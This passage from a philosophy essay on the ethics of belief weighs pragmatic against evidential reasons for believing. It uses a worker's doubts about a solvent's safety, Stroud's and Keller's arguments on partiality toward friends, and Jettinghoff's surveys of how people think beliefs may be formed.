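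John also avoids evidence rather than explaining it away. Papineau is willing to grant that people can't help responding to the evidence they have, just as they can't help blinking, though this wouldn't show that they ought to. The example therefore supports not looking into some questions, but it gives much less support to a worker who has read an alarming report and looks for excuses to dismiss it.

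In *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990), the philosopher Stephen Stich asked why anyone should value true beliefs at all. He argued that our idea of truth relies on one of many possible ways of matching beliefs to states of the world, and that we inherited it without comparing it with the others. True beliefs are also not always the most useful. A man who is right about when his flight leaves may catch a plane that crashes, when a false belief about the time would have made him miss it.

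But he could not have known beforehand that a mistake would save him. A worker who asks which belief about the solvent would be best for her children also needs a true answer to that question. Stich's challenge makes it harder to say that truth is valuable in itself, but it doesn't give her a way to tell which false beliefs would help her children.

If truth is valuable only as a means, epistemic reasons might just be practical reasons for people who want the truth. Kelly argued against this in a later paper, *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). Suppose someone doesn't want to know how a film ends, and a friend tells her anyway. Believing the friend serves none of her goals, but she now has a strong reason to do so. Papineau could reply that she can't help believing it, and that she would do nothing wrong if she didn't. Others might say that the reason comes from the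 goals of her community, whose members need to rely on one another's word.

### Partiality towards friends and children

Some philosophers think friendship can require a person to believe more than the evidence supports. In *Friendship and Belief* (2004), Simon Keller imagines Eric, whose friend Rebecca is about to read her poems at a café where the poetry is nearly always mediocre. Eric would expect a stranger's poems to be mediocre, but Keller thinks a good friend would be inclined to expect Rebecca's to be better.

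Sarah Stroud writes in *Epistemic Partiality in Friendship* (2006) that a good friend examines a damaging story about the other person more critically than a stranger would, looks harder for innocent explanations, and ends up thinking less badly of them. If friendship requires this, she argues, it may conflict with the usual standards for rational belief.

One could reply that friends owe each other kind treatment, not favourable beliefs. Eric can go to the reading, listen carefully and clap. But Rebecca may want him to have faith in her, and be hurt to learn that he was only being polite. Extra scrutiny of unfavourable evidence also needn't be irrational if the friend then weighs fairly whatever she finds. A defence lawyer looks for flaws only in the prosecution's case, but the court also hears from the prosecutor, whereas a loyal friend may have nobody to present the other side.

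The argument about friendship applies only partly to families. People choose their friends partly because they think well of them, so losing that good opinion may threaten the friendship. A mother can believe her son is a thief and still love him, visit him, pay for a lawyer and insist on a fair trial. But a child depends on his parents more than friends depend on each other, and it may hurt him more if they don't believe him.

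Parents also have duties that require an accurate view of their child. If the son did commit the robbery, he may need help to stop, and his mother can't give it while she denies that anything happened. If someone accuses him of hurting his sister, his mother owes both children the same loyalty, so loyalty gives her no reason to favour either child's account.

### Questions, beliefs and actions

The argument for useful beliefs seems stronger than it is when we don't distinguish between choosing which questions to consider, holding a belief, causing ourselves to hold it, and acting as if it were true. For example, a person can be right to leave a question alone even if she would be wrong to believe the answer she prefers.

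| What the worker might do | What could justify it | Whether her limited time supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the solvent's safety unexamined | Better uses for her time | Yes, if the answer matters less than what she does instead |
| Believe that it is safe | Evidence and, for pragmatists, the benefits of believing it | Only if the evidence she has had time for supports it |
| Cause herself to believe that it is safe | The benefits of the belief, less any harm it does | No, because wanting one answer is not a way of saving effort |
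| Act as if it were safe | The probabilities and the harm each mistake would do | Yes, if checking would take more than it is likely to save |

Bounded rationality therefore supports choosing which questions to pursue and acting under uncertainty. Friedman and Thorstad's work on inquiry belongs mainly to the first row. Bounded rationality also allows the worker to form a belief from a few reports, or from the word of a usually reliable colleague, if she would have accepted the opposite answer on equally good grounds. It doesn't support ending an inquiry only when she likes the answer. Even Cushman's defence of rationalisation works only if a person's behaviour contains information about the world.

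Making oneself believe something can take more effort than looking for the truth, because a person has to choose her company, avoid certain reading and perhaps forget why she is doing it. If making oneself believe this way is ever justified, it is justified by the good that the belief does.

### What people think they may believe

Jettinghoff asked Americans how far beliefs about facts should depend on accuracy, morality, social ties and feelings. The instructions told them to think about questions such as whether torture produces accurate information, not whether torture is wrong. Jettinghoff found the same three groups across five samples. "Empiricists" favoured accuracy over everything else. "Moralists" approved of both accuracy and morality but mostly rejected feelings and social ties. "Indiscriminates" approved of accuracy, morality and feelings to similar degrees, and objected less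 than the others to social ties.

In a sample of 1,249 people that resembled the American population in sex, political party and education, 20 per cent were empiricists, 49 per cent moralists and 31 per cent indiscriminates. These proportions are not very reliable, since the share of empiricists ranged from 10 to 35 per cent across the five samples. Some indiscriminates may just be people who agree with most statements on a questionnaire. The empiricists in this sample also approved of accuracy less strongly than the other two groups, so they may value it less than their name suggests.

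In two further experiments with about 2,500 people in all, Jettinghoff tested whether participants' reasoning matched these views. They took a test of analytic or emotional intelligence and received a false score, 20 percentiles above or below what they had predicted. They rated how useful the skill was before and after seeing the score. Only the indiscriminates clearly rated the skill as more useful after a good score than after a bad one. The difference was about 0.26 points on a scale from 0 to 4 in the first experiment and 0.16 in the second.

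Participants' views about belief may not explain this difference, because they described those views only after seeing their scores, and seeing the scores could have influenced what they said. In the second experiment, the difference between indiscriminates and moralists could also have been due to chance.

Jettinghoff describes two studies by Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo. In the first, from 2021, participants saw strong evidence that a man had possessed cocaine. They said that a detached observer should believe he had, but that his friend, who knew of the same evidence, ought to believe him innocent. In the second, from 2023, participants read a summary of research that either found or did not find that racial minorities tip less than White people. Those who read that minorities tip less rated the research worse. They said they did so partly because it was disrespectful to consider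 such differences, and that it was right for this to affect their judgement.

The participants in the cocaine study agree with Stroud about friendship, but that doesn't show that Stroud is right. These studies are better evidence about how people reason than about how they should, because, as Papineau points out, the fact that a society follows a practice doesn't mean that anyone ought to follow it.

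### Harm to other people

A pragmatist has to count a belief's effects on everyone, unless only the believer's own interests matter. Counting everyone can make it irrational to hold a belief that pleases the believer's friends. The worker's mistaken opinion about a law costs her only half a cent on average. But if the law would harm ten million people as much as it harms her, her mistake costs them $50,000 in total on average, far more than the $1,000 she would lose by disagreeing with her workmates. Since the ballot is secret, she could also keep quiet at lunch and vote for what the evidence supports.

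A belief can also harm the people it is meant to help. Suppose that if the worker thinks the solvent is dangerous, there is a 10 per cent chance she will panic and quit, which would cost the family $20,000 in wages. Believing it is safe would prevent this and save them $2,000 on average. But she would also stop changing her clothes before going home to her children. If this raised the chance of one of them getting an illness as bad for the family as losing $150,000 by 1 percentage point, the average harm would be $1,500, and the family would still gain from her belief. If it raised the chance by 2 points, the average harm would be $3,000 and the family would lose.

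She can't tell which of these is true without estimating how dangerous the solvent is, and an honest estimate may make it impossible for her to believe it is safe. If she skips the estimate, she risks her children's health as the shipowner risked his passengers' lives, though unlike him she shares the danger. Her employer could reduce the risk to her children, whatever she believes, by making everyone shower and change before leaving the plant.
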